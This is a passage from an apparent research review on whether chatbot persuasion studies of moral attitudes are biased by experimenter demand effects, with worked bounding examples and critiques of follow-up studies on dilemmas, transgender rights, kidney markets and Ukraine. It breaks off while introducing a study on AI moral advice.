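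In a further experiment, the same people did a task first without any such message and then with the strong one. About 65% moved the way the researchers had asked, 30% did not move, and 5% moved the opposite way. So most people will comply if researchers ask them outright, but it is still an open question how close an ordinary study comes to doing that.

Mummolo and Peterson tested whether an experiment's measured effect changes when participants know the hypothesis. They repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys with more than 12,000 people. In one experiment, participants read about a welfare recipient who was either lazy or unlucky, then said how much they would restrict access to welfare. In another, they read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and was either a democracy or not, then said whether the United States should use force against it. Before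 the experiment, some participants, chosen at random, read a hint about the hypothesis or a plain statement of it. In one survey, some instead read that the researchers expected the opposite of the usual result.

None of this information made the experiments' effects reliably larger. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, the bonus increased the effect of democracy on support for force by 14 percentage points and the effect of the welfare recipient's description by about five points. It made no detectable difference among people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics.

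The researchers also looked for participants who might have guessed a hypothesis on their own. People who correctly guessed the purpose of their first experiment showed an effect about six percentage points larger in their second, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. Even if participants' guesses caused the whole difference, they would have raised the average effect only from about 18 points to about 21.

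*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) is closer to this report's subject. Its 2,254 participants came from Prolific, the panel Allen and Caviola used, and the three tasks were a dictator game, a moral dilemma and an attempt to change attitudes towards a group. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants believed the study was about, but the researchers found no sign that it changed participants' choices in the game, judgments of the dilemma or feelings about the group.

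*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* (Coles, Wyatt and Frank, 2025) combined 252 results from 52 studies that had told participants what to expect. On average, answers moved towards the stated hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). The prediction interval, which estimates where the effect in a new study would fall, ran from −0.46 to 0.89. A researcher planning a study therefore can't assume a demand effect of about 0.2, because it could be several times larger, or answers could move away from the hypothesis and hide a real effect.

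### Why the tests reach different conclusions

Part of the disagreement is about whether participants took in what the researchers told them. Gaurav Sood, in *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), objected that few participants learned the hypothesis from the information Mummolo and Peterson gave them. In most of the Qualtrics comparisons, that information raised the share of people who could identify the hypothesis afterwards by less than ten percentage points. Suppose learning the hypothesis shifts a participant's answers by 0.3 standard deviations, but only 10 in every 100 people who didn't already know it learn it from the information. The average shift among those 100 people is then 0.03 standard deviations, which even a large survey could easily miss.

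Mummolo and Peterson also noticed the inattention, and regard it as one reason why ordinary surveys are fairly safe. Both readings can be right, because demand won't distort a survey much if people skim it, but we can't infer much from that about people who are paying attention. De Quidt and colleagues found that their messages had more effect on the attentive members of a representative panel in which about 65% failed an attention check. A chatbot conversation requires more attention than a line of instructions, and a person who has typed four replies to a case against eating meat knows which side the chatbot was on. Sood's objection may also apply to the 2025 psychology experiments, because many participants can remain unaware of a hypothesis even when average beliefs about it clearly change.

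It also matters how hard it is for participants to help researchers get the result they expect. In Mummolo and Peterson's welfare experiment, a participant who read about the lazy recipient and wanted to help had to realise that others were reading about an unlucky one, work out which group should be harsher, and then answer more harshly than they otherwise would. De Quidt and colleagues told participants whether to raise or lower their responses. Chatbot studies are much more like the second case, because the participant only has to move towards the chatbot's position.

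The effect of participants' guesses may also depend on what the study measures. Fung, Hauser and Jacobson (2026), in *Participant Non-Naïveté and Effect Sizes*, tested 12 tasks from research on judgement and decision-making. Telling participants the true purpose did not consistently enlarge the effects, although earlier researchers had found that it did for tasks about feelings. Moral ratings may fall between these two kinds of task. A verdict on a trolley dilemma resembles other judgements, while a rating of how bad it is to harm a chimpanzee may depend more on a feeling that people can summon.

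Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) gave the two groups they were comparing strong, opposite messages about how the researchers wanted them to respond, as a researcher trying to mislead might do. This should distort a comparison about as much as demand ever could. In four classic economics experiments, the messages never eliminated or reversed a real effect, but in the larger online samples they sometimes produced an effect where there was none. For chatbot studies, this suggests that demand is a more plausible explanation of a small shift than of a large one.

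In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude from the evidence in economics that these effects probably have a limited impact and that good design normally deals with them. That seems fair for experiments that keep their purpose in the background. It is less clear that the conclusion applies to experiments whose whole procedure is to argue for one answer.

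### Does asking twice give the game away?

Psychologists have long worried that a pre-post design makes this problem worse, because a person who answers the same question before and after a conversation can see what the researchers are measuring. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this by asking some participants the question twice and others only at the end. Across six studies, asking twice made the estimates much more precise and introduced little or no bias.

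Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated the exercise with six classic political science experiments and three kinds of sample. They also found little bias, though asking twice slightly shrank the effects. Demand would normally enlarge the effects, so the shrinkage is more like what one would see if some people stuck to their first answer to appear consistent.

These results support the use of pre-post designs, but they concern only the demand created by the first question. If a chatbot's arguments make the wanted answer obvious, they do so both for people who answer once and for people who answer twice, so comparing the two groups can't reveal the effect. Asking a question again is also milder than Allen and Caviola's procedure in the digital-humans study, which showed people their earlier answers and invited them to make changes.

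### Putting limits on the demand effect

De Quidt and colleagues' method lets researchers put limits on an effect without knowing how large the demand in their study is. They ask some participants in each group to go up and others to go down. Call the average rating y1 in the persuasion group and y0 in the control group. A plus sign marks people who read that the researchers expect higher ratings, and a minus sign marks people who read that they expect lower ones. The persuasive effect without demand should then lie between

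y1(−) − y0(+) and y1(+) − y0(−).

If the messages influence answers more than the clues already in the study do, each group's own view lies between its minus average and its plus average. The effect is smallest if the persuasion group's own view is at its minus average and the control group's is at its plus average, and largest if the reverse is true.

Suppose the researchers in the invented meat study add these messages just before the final rating.

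| Group | Lower ratings expected (−) | No message | Higher ratings expected (+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard the case against meat | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Chatted about autumn | 41 | 43 | 45 |

The lower limit is 51 − 45 = 6 points and the upper limit is 53 − 41 = 12. Since the first ratings have a standard deviation of 30, the range is 0.20 to 0.40 standard deviations. In a real study, the researchers would widen it further to allow for sampling error. At least 6 of the 9 points appear to be genuine.

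But the true effect in this example is 4, which lies outside the limits. The method failed because the mild message was weaker than the chatbot's arguments as a clue to what the researchers wanted. In de Quidt and colleagues' model, a participant combines a clue of strength c with a message of strength m into a new guess:

(c + m) ÷ (1 + c × m).

For the people who heard the case against meat, c is 0.6. If a weak message tells them that the researchers expect lower ratings, m might be −0.2, and the new guess is 0.4 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.45. After reading the message, these people still think, on balance, that the researchers want higher ratings. Demand therefore adds 4.5 points to their own view of 46, which gives the 51 in the table after rounding.

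A message that completely convinces people has an m of −1 or 1 and overrides every other clue. The persuasion group's averages would then be 36 and 56, and the control group's would be 32 and 52. The limits become 36 − 52 = −16 and 56 − 32 = 24. The range between them includes the true effect but also zero, so it can't show that the chatbot persuaded anybody.

Researchers face the same choice in real experiments. De Quidt and colleagues tested whether paying people makes them press keys faster. With mild messages, the effect of pay was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations. With strong messages, the range widened to between 0.23 and 1.21, but the effect was still positive.

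Chatbot effects are usually smaller. Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.36 standard deviations for an openly persuasive chat. If both groups respond to messages as much as the average group in the economics tasks, and the result sits in the middle of the range, mild messages would give limits of 0.23 and 0.49, and strong ones would give −0.24 and 0.96. Only the mild range excludes zero, and for an openly persuasive chatbot it is hard to be confident that the mild test is enough.

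### More or less demand with a chatbot?

Demand effects are likely to be stronger in these experiments than in an ordinary survey. Participants can usually tell by the second message that the model is trying to persuade them. Because the researchers supplied the model, participants may assume the researchers share its position. If their earlier answers are on the screen, participants can easily see which way to move the slider and then move it. De Quidt and colleagues estimated that pleasing the researcher was worth about a fifth of a one-cent incentive in their key-pressing task. That is a weak motive, but participants giving a moral rating in an anonymous survey have no financial incentive to resist it.

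In some studies the model also argues for the answer that sounds kinder. People may then move towards it to look good, whatever they think the hypothesis is. Mummolo and Peterson treat this social desirability bias as a separate problem, since the admirable answer need not be the one the researchers want. Many people admire concern for animals, for example. Kidney sales and trolley dilemmas have no obviously admirable answer, so they give a cleaner test of persuasion.

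On the other hand, participants are usually anonymous, and there is no human in the conversation to please. Anonymity seems to matter. De Quidt and colleagues collected four earlier dictator-game experiments that varied how anonymous people were and one in Sierra Leone that varied whether a white foreigner was present. These changes altered giving by about 21% on average, close to the 17% difference between the two mild messages in their own dictator game. People may have had other reasons to give less when nobody was watching, so some of the 21% may not come from their guesses about what the experimenters wanted.

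Being watched might even make people resist a machine's advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) had 220 people on Prolific sort blurred images, with an AI suggesting answers. All of them knew they would have a short video call with the researcher at the end. Half also knew that he would review how often they had followed the AI and compare them with other people. That half switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often, a drop of about a tenth, and got fewer images right, although only correct answers could earn them a bonus.

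Almog varied what people thought an observer would see, not what they thought he expected to find. His result still makes it risky to assume that participants in chatbot studies want to agree with the chatbot. A participant who correctly guesses that the researchers are testing whether AI can manipulate people may be determined to show that they can't be manipulated, which would make the persuasive effect look smaller.

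Researchers can ask participants what they thought a study was about. Tabach did so in an experiment in which 21 people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot's help, some after being warned that software would check their text for AI writing. None guessed the purpose, but with so few people, the true rate of correct guesses could still be as high as about one in seven. The chatbot also wasn't arguing for anything, so the result may not apply to persuasion studies. Allen and Caviola ended their study by asking about the model's manner and the novelty of its points. They didn't ask what participants thought the researchers hoped to find, though that question would have been easy to add.

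Asking participants what they think the researchers wanted can show whether they had a guess, but they may have formed it only after changing their answer. People who have just changed their answer may infer that the researchers wanted them to.

### What a control group on another topic can remove

Allen and Caviola's two groups discussed different beings and served as each other's controls. This design controls for a general willingness to change ratings, but not for participants guessing which rating is expected to change. Suppose a study of meat eating had a control group that argued with the model about kidney sales, and everyone rated both practices. Participants who argued about meat eating could still guess that the study was meant to change their rating of it.

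In de Quidt and colleagues' model, the bias left in the meat result after subtracting the control group's change is

(responsiveness × guess in the persuasion group) − (responsiveness × guess in the control group).

The demand effects in the two groups cancel if willingness to help the researchers, multiplied by the guess about which answer would help, is the same in both. An argument about kidney sales may make the control group just as willing to help, but it doesn't tell them which answer to the meat question would do so. Their guess on that question stays close to zero, so there is little to cancel the demand effect in the other group.

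Researchers could have the model argue *for* eating meat in the control group, which would keep the topic the same. Demand would then add perhaps 6 points in one group and subtract 6 in the other, so it would account for 12 points of the difference between the groups instead of 6. This design is good for removing a general drift in people's answers, but it increases the bias from demand.

### Crossing persuasion with a stated expectation

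A better experiment would vary the argument and participants' guesses about the study separately. Participants would first rate how much they agree with a claim, for example that people should be free to sell a kidney. Half would then hear the case for it from a chatbot, and half would have a placebo conversation. Each half would be split into three groups, making six in total. Just before the second rating, one group in each half would read that they would be doing the researchers a favour by giving a higher rating than they otherwise would, another would read the same about a lower rating, and the third would read nothing.

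The message should come after the conversation so that it can't change what people say to the model or how closely they read its replies. Its strong wording is appropriate because it has to outweigh the whole conversation as a clue to what the researchers want. Participants would say what they thought the researchers wanted only after the second rating, and their answers would show whether the message had worked.

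This design can give a single estimate as well as the limits described above. When everyone in both groups is convinced that the researchers want a higher rating, the difference between the groups no longer reflects differences in what people guessed. In the meat example with fully convincing messages, the difference is 56 − 52 = 4 points among people asked to rate higher, and 36 − 32 = 4 points among those asked to rate lower. Without a message, it is 9 points. The fall from 9 to 4 would show that demand had produced more than half of the apparent effect. If the difference stayed at 9, the researchers could largely rule demand out.

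The people who got no message would provide a check. In the example, the persuasion group's 52 is near the top of its range of 36 to 56, so these people were already answering much as they would if someone had asked them to give higher answers. The control group's 43 is almost exactly in the middle of its range.

If changes in rating have a standard deviation of 15 points, the study would need about 1,800 people, 300 in each of the six groups, to have roughly a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 9 points to 4. Researchers who have already planned a chatbot experiment could run a cheaper version by repeating one question at the end, this time with a message, for every participant. De Quidt and colleagues found that repeating a task in this way gave much the same results as using separate groups.

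The single estimate assumes that the messages convince people and that the two groups respond to them equally. Researchers can test the second assumption by comparing how far the messages move each group. If the groups differ, averaging the results from the upward and downward messages removes most of the remaining bias. A harder problem is that a message might change people's own views. Participants may think that researchers who study kidney sales know something about the subject, and treat the researchers' wishes as a reason to change their minds. Wording the message as a favour makes this less likely than wording it as a prediction.

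Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure only how far participants' guesses move the rating. It couldn't distinguish a person who wrote down a number to be helpful from one who, like some people with the rubber hand, came to believe it. To tell the two apart, researchers need an answer that participants don't connect with the study, as in an obfuscated follow-up, or a choice that requires them to give something up, such as a real donation.

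## Attitudes measured again days or weeks later

Researchers often assume that people who changed a rating only to please them will revert once the study is over, so a shift still present weeks later must be sincere. Follow-ups require finding and paying the same people again, and some don't return. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, calls such follow-ups rare, but experiments on sacrificial dilemmas, everyday wrongdoing, transgender rights and kidney sales have included them. In each experiment, part of the shift seemed to outlast the conversation, though how much depends heavily on the comparison used.

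### Two chatbots with rival ethics

Lyu and colleagues set up two versions of GPT-4o, one arguing from deontological principles and the other from utilitarian ones. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models and immediately judged it again. Two weeks later, they judged all 20 again without a model.

Counting how often people reject the harm wouldn't show why they reject it. Someone who won't kill one person to save five may feel strongly about killing, or may just not care much how many people are saved. Lyu and colleagues separated these motives with process dissociation, a method the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013. A dilemma is *congruent* if the harm is wrong under both utilitarianism and deontology, and *incongruent* if it is wrong only under deontology.

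The method assumes that a person goes by the outcome with probability U. When they don't, they reject the harm simply because it is harm with probability D, and otherwise accept it. The expected rejection rates are therefore

congruent: U + (1 − U) × D

incongruent: (1 − U) × D.

U is the congruent rate minus the incongruent rate, and D is the incongruent rate divided by 1 − U. Suppose a group rejects the harm in 85% of congruent judgements and 55% of incongruent ones. Then U = 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30 and D = 0.55 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.79. If the rates later fell to 65% and 35%, U would still be 0.30, but D would drop to 0.50. The group would have become more willing to do harm without giving more weight to outcomes.

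The formula for D divides by zero when U is 1, so Lyu and colleagues removed anyone who answered as a perfect utilitarian, one person in the first study and four in the second. If the utilitarian model had made them answer that way, removing them would make its effect look smaller.

The two groups started out almost identical, but after the conversations, each group scored clearly higher on the inclination its model had argued for.

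| Difference between the two groups (d) | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological inclination | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian inclination | 0.98 | 0.73 |

About 59% of the deontological difference and 74% of the utilitarian one remained. Lyu and colleagues describe this as "only slight decay", which understates the deontological decline. Both groups' scores fell, from 0.60 to 0.37 in the deontological group and from 0.60 to 0.44 in the utilitarian group. Only the deontological fall was statistically significant, and Lyu and colleagues suggest on this basis that utilitarian shifts last better. With about 60 people in each group, the difference between the two falls could easily be chance.

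This first study had no control group, so the researchers could compare the two groups with each other but not with people who judged the same dilemmas three times without a model. Their second study, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with that group, the deontological model's group scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination and 0.75 lower on utilitarian inclination. The utilitarian model's group scored 0.67 higher on utilitarian inclination and about the same on deontological inclination. The researchers didn't test these people again later, so this study can't show whether the effects lasted.

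Both studies also measured participants' inclinations on the same dilemmas they had discussed, so someone who remembered the model's verdicts could score as more utilitarian without applying utilitarian reasoning to any new case.

In the second study, participants also rated 11 imaginary new policies that the models had not discussed, including free choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private guns and the use of torture against terrorists. Lyu and colleagues estimated how much each model changed views on these policies indirectly, by changing participants' moral inclinations. By raising deontological inclination, the deontological model reduced agreement with ten of the policies by 0.22 to 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, and reduced willingness to vote for all 11. The utilitarian model had no detectable indirect effect through utilitarian inclination on views of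 any of the policies.

Lyu and colleagues had predicted this. They reasoned that introducing a policy is an act, and that people who fear doing wrong would rather leave things as they are. Still, the result is odd if participants had changed their principles. Deontologists have an obvious reason to oppose torture, but less obvious reasons to oppose both abortion rights and gun restrictions. These participants had just heard many reasons to reject proposed actions, and may have kept rejecting them out of habit. The indirect effects are also only correlational, like those in Allen and Caviola's mediation analysis.

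### When the chatbot opposes the first answer

Teng and colleagues asked people to rate eight mildly immoral acts. Each participant discussed four of the acts, for five minutes each, with a chatbot that argued against their first rating. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Of the 53 participants, 47 rated all eight acts again about two weeks later.

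| Scenarios | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

After subtracting the fall in ratings of the neutral scenarios, the chatbot's arguments for leniency had lowered ratings by 0.47 points both straight after the chat and two weeks later. Teng and colleagues report that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from the earlier ones.

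A more serious worry is regression to the mean. Suppose 100 people all think an act deserves a 5 but answer carelessly, so that each time a random half say 3 and the rest say 7. Nobody tries to persuade them.

| First answer | Average first time | Average second time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people who said 3 | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| 50 people who said 7 | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| All 100 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A chatbot that argued with each of these people would seem to have made the lenient stricter and the strict more lenient. A control group with both lenient and strict answers would seem stable, because the rises and falls would cancel out. Teng and colleagues' neutral condition mixed high and low ratings in this way. Their overall index of persuasion had the same weakness. For the discussed scenarios, it counted any move in the chatbot's direction as positive, so regression in either direction added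 to the score. For the neutral scenarios, it counted rises as positive and falls as negative, so they could cancel out.

The researchers reply that they checked for regression to the mean by splitting the neutral scenarios into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below it. Average ratings in neither group changed detectably in the few minutes before the second rating, but ratings of the scenarios the chatbot had argued about did. This is good evidence that regression didn't cause the immediate shifts.

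The check is less convincing for the follow-up. Between the second and third ratings, the high neutral ratings fell significantly, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. They conclude that persuasion lasted regardless of regression. But the persuasive effect is the difference between these two sets of ratings, and it shrinks if the neutral ratings fall towards the persuaded ones. The published check doesn't compare the whole change from first to third rating with the change in neutral scenarios that started equally high, so regression could still account for some of the two-week result.

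Participants' views on punishment changed much less. There was a small overall effect straight after the chats, but it had disappeared two weeks later. Teng and colleagues point out that their chatbot targeted views on immorality, not punishment. However, people who had come to see an act as less wrong would normally want a milder punishment too.

Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, because they rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But similar ratings don't show this, since people can like a chatbot and still know that it is trying to persuade them. It is also unclear what "convincing" means for a chatbot that asks about cats and dogs. With 53 people, the study would often have missed a modest difference in either rating. The researchers could have asked participants whether the chatbot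 had tried to change their view, and in which direction.

### Transgender rights after a week

Crabtree and colleagues had a much larger sample and a real control group, but a shorter delay. They modelled their chatbot on deep canvassing, in which trained volunteers hold open, non-judgmental conversations, often on the doorstep. Broockman and Kalla found in 2016 that such conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The chatbot's effects looked less durable. The figures below include the team's corrections for dropout.

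| Outcome | Straight after | One week later | 95% interval after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with transgender rights (SD units) | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 |
| Willingness to act in support (SD units) | 0.23 | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.17 |
| Warmth towards transgender people (0 to 100) | 3.9 | 1.7 | −0.7 to 4.7 |

None of the effects is statistically significant after one week, and Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the gains faded. That conclusion fits willingness to act, where the effect shrank by about four fifths, but not agreement with transgender rights, where the estimate hardly changed. The latter estimate became less certain because the sample fell from 2,681 people to 1,155. The effect on moral attitudes was small from the start, and may have lasted the full week or disappeared.

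To measure willingness to act, the researchers asked participants how likely they were to sign petitions, share messages online or talk to friends. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to finish by suggesting action, so participants answered these questions soon after it had politely urged them to do something. Some may have said yes out of courtesy, while others may have meant it but lost their enthusiasm within the week.

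Dropout makes the later results hard to trust. Crabtree and colleagues recalculated the effects under the worst-case assumption about how the people who dropped out differed from the rest. Under that assumption, the immediate effect on willingness to act was still above zero, but none of the effects measured a week later were.

The team also looked at whether the chatbot suited its arguments to each person. Before the chat, a questionnaire measured how much participants valued care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. GPT-4o had instructions to frame its case accordingly, but it relied mainly on fairness in about nine out of ten conversations. When its two main themes matched the participant's two main values, warmth straight after the chat was about five points higher than when neither matched. The analysis a week later compared people who had felt equally warm straight after the chat.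 Matching predicted no further gain among them, which doesn't show that the extra warmth had vanished. The researchers didn't assign matching at random, so people whose values the chatbot matched may have been easier to persuade for other reasons.

### Kidney markets after 18 weeks

Jordan Sheen's master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, followed people for longer than any of these studies. Sheen had 632 Americans rate legal kidney markets from 1 (completely against) to 9 (completely for). Those in the control group then wrote a paragraph about their own view. The others spent about four minutes with GPT-3.5, which argued for legalisation by appealing to one of four things: the lives a market would save, people's right to decide about their own bodies, sympathy for patients, or a story about someone who needed a transplant. The table gives the change from people's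 first rating in standardised units (d). The thesis doesn't report d for the immediate change in the story group, but its test result implies 0.52.

| Type of argument | Straight after | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Deontological | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Emotional | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Story | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
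| None (control group) | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The table gives no good reason to think that the effects of stories last longer than those of calculations about lives saved. Sheen reports that only stories still worked at seven weeks. The estimate for stories (0.22) just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance and those for the other arguments (0.19 and 0.18) did not, but the three barely differ. A direct test found no sign that the groups had changed by different amounts (p = 0.77).

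The claim of an 18-week effect has a similar problem. Among participants who had talked with the chatbot and were still in the study, support had risen by a statistically significant amount, from 3.95 to 4.27, while the control group's support had hardly changed. In Sheen's direct comparison, however, the chatbot group had moved significantly further than the control group straight after the chat (d = 0.42) and at one week (0.26), but not at seven weeks (0.14) or 18 weeks.

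Only 350 people remained at 18 weeks, 85 of them in the control group. Sheen gives the difference at that point as 0.13, but the thesis's test result implies about 0.18, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.42. That range includes both zero and the entire immediate effect, so the study is too small to show whether the shift lasted four months.

In a second study, with 867 people, GPT-4o argued for either kidney markets or free trade and attributed views on the issue to one of the main American political parties. The difference from the control group fell from 0.36 to 0.13 within a week and was no longer significant. Sheen also asked people to write down an argument they had heard and to say how vividly they remembered the conversation. People with more vivid memories had shifted slightly more, but vividness accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation in how much people shifted.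 Those who remembered the argument accurately had shifted no more than those who didn't.

If remembering the model's reasons kept the new attitudes in place, we would expect those attitudes to last better in people who remembered the reasons accurately. The result is therefore slight evidence against the view that the model's reasons changed people's attitudes. It doesn't rule that view out, because people often reach a conclusion for good reasons and later remember only the conclusion.

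### A follow-up in disguise

In all these studies, participants had good reason to connect the follow-up with the original conversation. Teng and colleagues emailed their participants a link, reminded them on WhatsApp and telephoned those who still hadn't answered. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) used an obfuscated follow-up, which hides the connection. His topic was American support for Ukraine, so his results apply to moral questions only by analogy.

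Walter asked 811 Americans to rate their position on support for Ukraine from 1 (ending all support) to 7 (doing whatever it takes for Ukraine to win). He left out people who chose the middle option, keeping support at its current level. GPT-4o then tried for up to six minutes to move participants towards that option. About a month later, 70.1% of the original participants completed a survey that included the same question among unrelated ones. This survey was posted on Prolific from a different researcher account and had a new layout and colour scheme.

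Straight after the chat, the persuaded group had moved 0.39 points closer to the middle than the control group, or about 0.42 standard deviations. A third of the persuaded group had moved towards the middle, compared with 9% of the control group. The effect was still statistically significant in the disguised survey, although Walter shows its size only on a graph. The people who returned had responded to the original chat about as strongly as the full sample, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the result.

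Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but its instructions were to validate people's opinions and leave them more confident. The measured effect is therefore the difference between a chatbot that urged people to change their opinions and one that encouraged them not to. Since nobody began in the middle, regression to the mean would normally bring some people in both groups closer to it. The control chatbot may have prevented some of that movement, which would exaggerate the persuasive effect.

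Walter gives several reasons to doubt that demand produced his result. His effect of 0.42 is over three times the average of 0.13 that de Quidt and colleagues found with mild messages. But their strong messages produced gaps of about 0.6, and six minutes of open argument may be closer to a strong message. He also suggests that participants couldn't tell whether the researcher wanted them to change their minds or to resist. That is possible, but he had instructed the chatbot to make clear that it thought the moderate position was best. The disguised survey is better evidence, because participants who didn't recognise it had no reason to repeat an answer to please him.

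The disguise may be harder to maintain for moral questions. Americans saw plenty of surveys and news about Ukraine, so another question about it would not have seemed strange. Someone who had argued with a chatbot about selling kidneys would be more likely to notice a second survey on the subject a month later. Researchers could hide the question among many others on medical ethics, then ask people afterwards whether anything had seemed familiar.

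Walter's second experiment, on immigration, had no follow-up. He compared the chatbot with human persuaders, who could earn a dollar for success, and with a written list of the same arguments. Participants enjoyed the chatbot most and thought it addressed their concerns best, but it moved them no further towards the middle than the other methods did. That suggests pleasant treatment may not add much to persuasion. However, Walter again excluded people who started in the middle, and this time he had no control group that received no persuasion. Regression to the mean could have produced some of the movement in all three groups and made the methods look more alike than they were.

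### Does a lasting shift have to be sincere?

Teng and colleagues, like Lyu and colleagues, write about internalisation. Both teams assume that people who had changed an answer to please the researchers would later change it back, but it isn't obvious why they would. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, points out that participants lose almost nothing by changing a stated belief in an experiment. They lose just as little by repeating the changed answer two weeks later.

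Participants may remember their earlier answers. A single rating, as in the kidney study, is easiest to remember. Answers to Lyu and colleagues' 20 dilemmas are harder, although each was only a yes or no. Lyu and colleagues considered two weeks long enough to limit the influence of memory, but they didn't test what people remembered. Sheen's second study asked participants to recall their ratings from before and after the chat. Researchers could compare such recollections with the real ratings to see how many people could repeat an old answer on purpose.

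People may also want to look consistent, which may be why asking twice slightly reduced the effects in Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler's experiments. At a follow-up, though, people's most recent answer is the one they gave after the persuasion, so the same desire would preserve the shift, whether or not they had meant it.

A demand effect, in which participants give the answer they think the researchers want, can last as long as they recognise the researchers and remember which side the chatbot took. A follow-up survey that hides its connection to the study removes this pressure, but people can still repeat an old answer to be consistent. It also doesn't rule out deference, since a person who trusted the chatbot's verdict may go on trusting it in private.

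An experiment could measure how long a pure demand effect lasts. Participants would rate a moral question, have a placebo conversation, and rate the question again. Before the second rating, half would read that a higher rating would help the researchers. Two weeks later, everyone would answer again without the message. If those who had read it still gave higher ratings, persistence in the chatbot studies would be weak evidence of sincerity. If their ratings had returned to normal, Lyu and colleagues' inference would look much stronger.

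Treating a shift that fades as a demand effect is equally risky, because people forget arguments they sincerely accepted, think of objections that a one-sided chatbot left out, or talk to friends who still hold the old view. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large British study, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month, but the part that disappeared may have been sincere at the time.

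Demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think researchers want, would not clearly fade when participants know that the follow-up belongs to the same study. Crabtree and colleagues' participants answered the same questions for the same team, so anyone who had wanted to help could have done so again, but their willingness to act still fell. Perhaps they no longer cared what the researchers wanted, but an ordinary loss of enthusiasm explains the fall at least as well.

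Researchers could separate these possibilities by randomly sending half of their participants a follow-up survey openly linked to the original study and the other half a disguised one, after the same delay. If the persuasive effect was larger in the open survey, the difference would estimate how much the link still influenced people's answers. If the effect faded equally in both, the cause would more likely be forgetting or second thoughts.

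## Experiments that remove the reasons or change the speaker

A follow-up survey can show whether a changed answer lasts, but not whether the model's arguments changed it. To test this, some researchers have removed the arguments and left only the verdict, while others have kept the model's words and changed who people thought was speaking.

### A verdict without an argument

In May 2023, Krügel and colleagues gave members of an American online panel the footbridge dilemma, along with a short exchange in which someone asks whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The reply was an answer that ChatGPT had given, either for or against the sacrifice. Some participants read the whole answer, and others read only the sentence with the verdict. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser. The published version,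 *Justification optional* (2026), covers 1,269 people. The table gives the share who judged it right to push the stranger.

| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral adviser, verdict only | 78% | 19% | 59 |

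Most people normally reject the push, but more than three quarters of those who read a single sentence in favour of it agreed. The arguments don't seem to have helped. Averaged over the two sources, the gap was six or seven points smaller with an argument than without one. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 points smaller to 3 points larger, so any benefit is probably small.

The gaps are probably overestimates, because Krügel and colleagues analysed only the people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. This excluded anyone who had skimmed the advice, and those people were the least likely to follow it.

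Participants found ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they didn't follow it any more often. Krügel and colleagues think that people take advice because it offers an easy escape from a dilemma, and justify doing so afterward. Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT also found it more plausible, although the text was identical. In Krügel and colleagues' view, these people knew that a chatbot has no moral authority, so they told themselves that its advice made sense. But people may instead expect less of a chatbot and be more impressed by the same text. Krügel and colleagues reply that this could only be true if random assignment had failed. That is wrong, because the label itself could change how plausible the advice seems.

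### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) replaced the trolley problem with choices people might actually face. In one, somebody has promised to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds they could get $300 online. Participants said what the person should do on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

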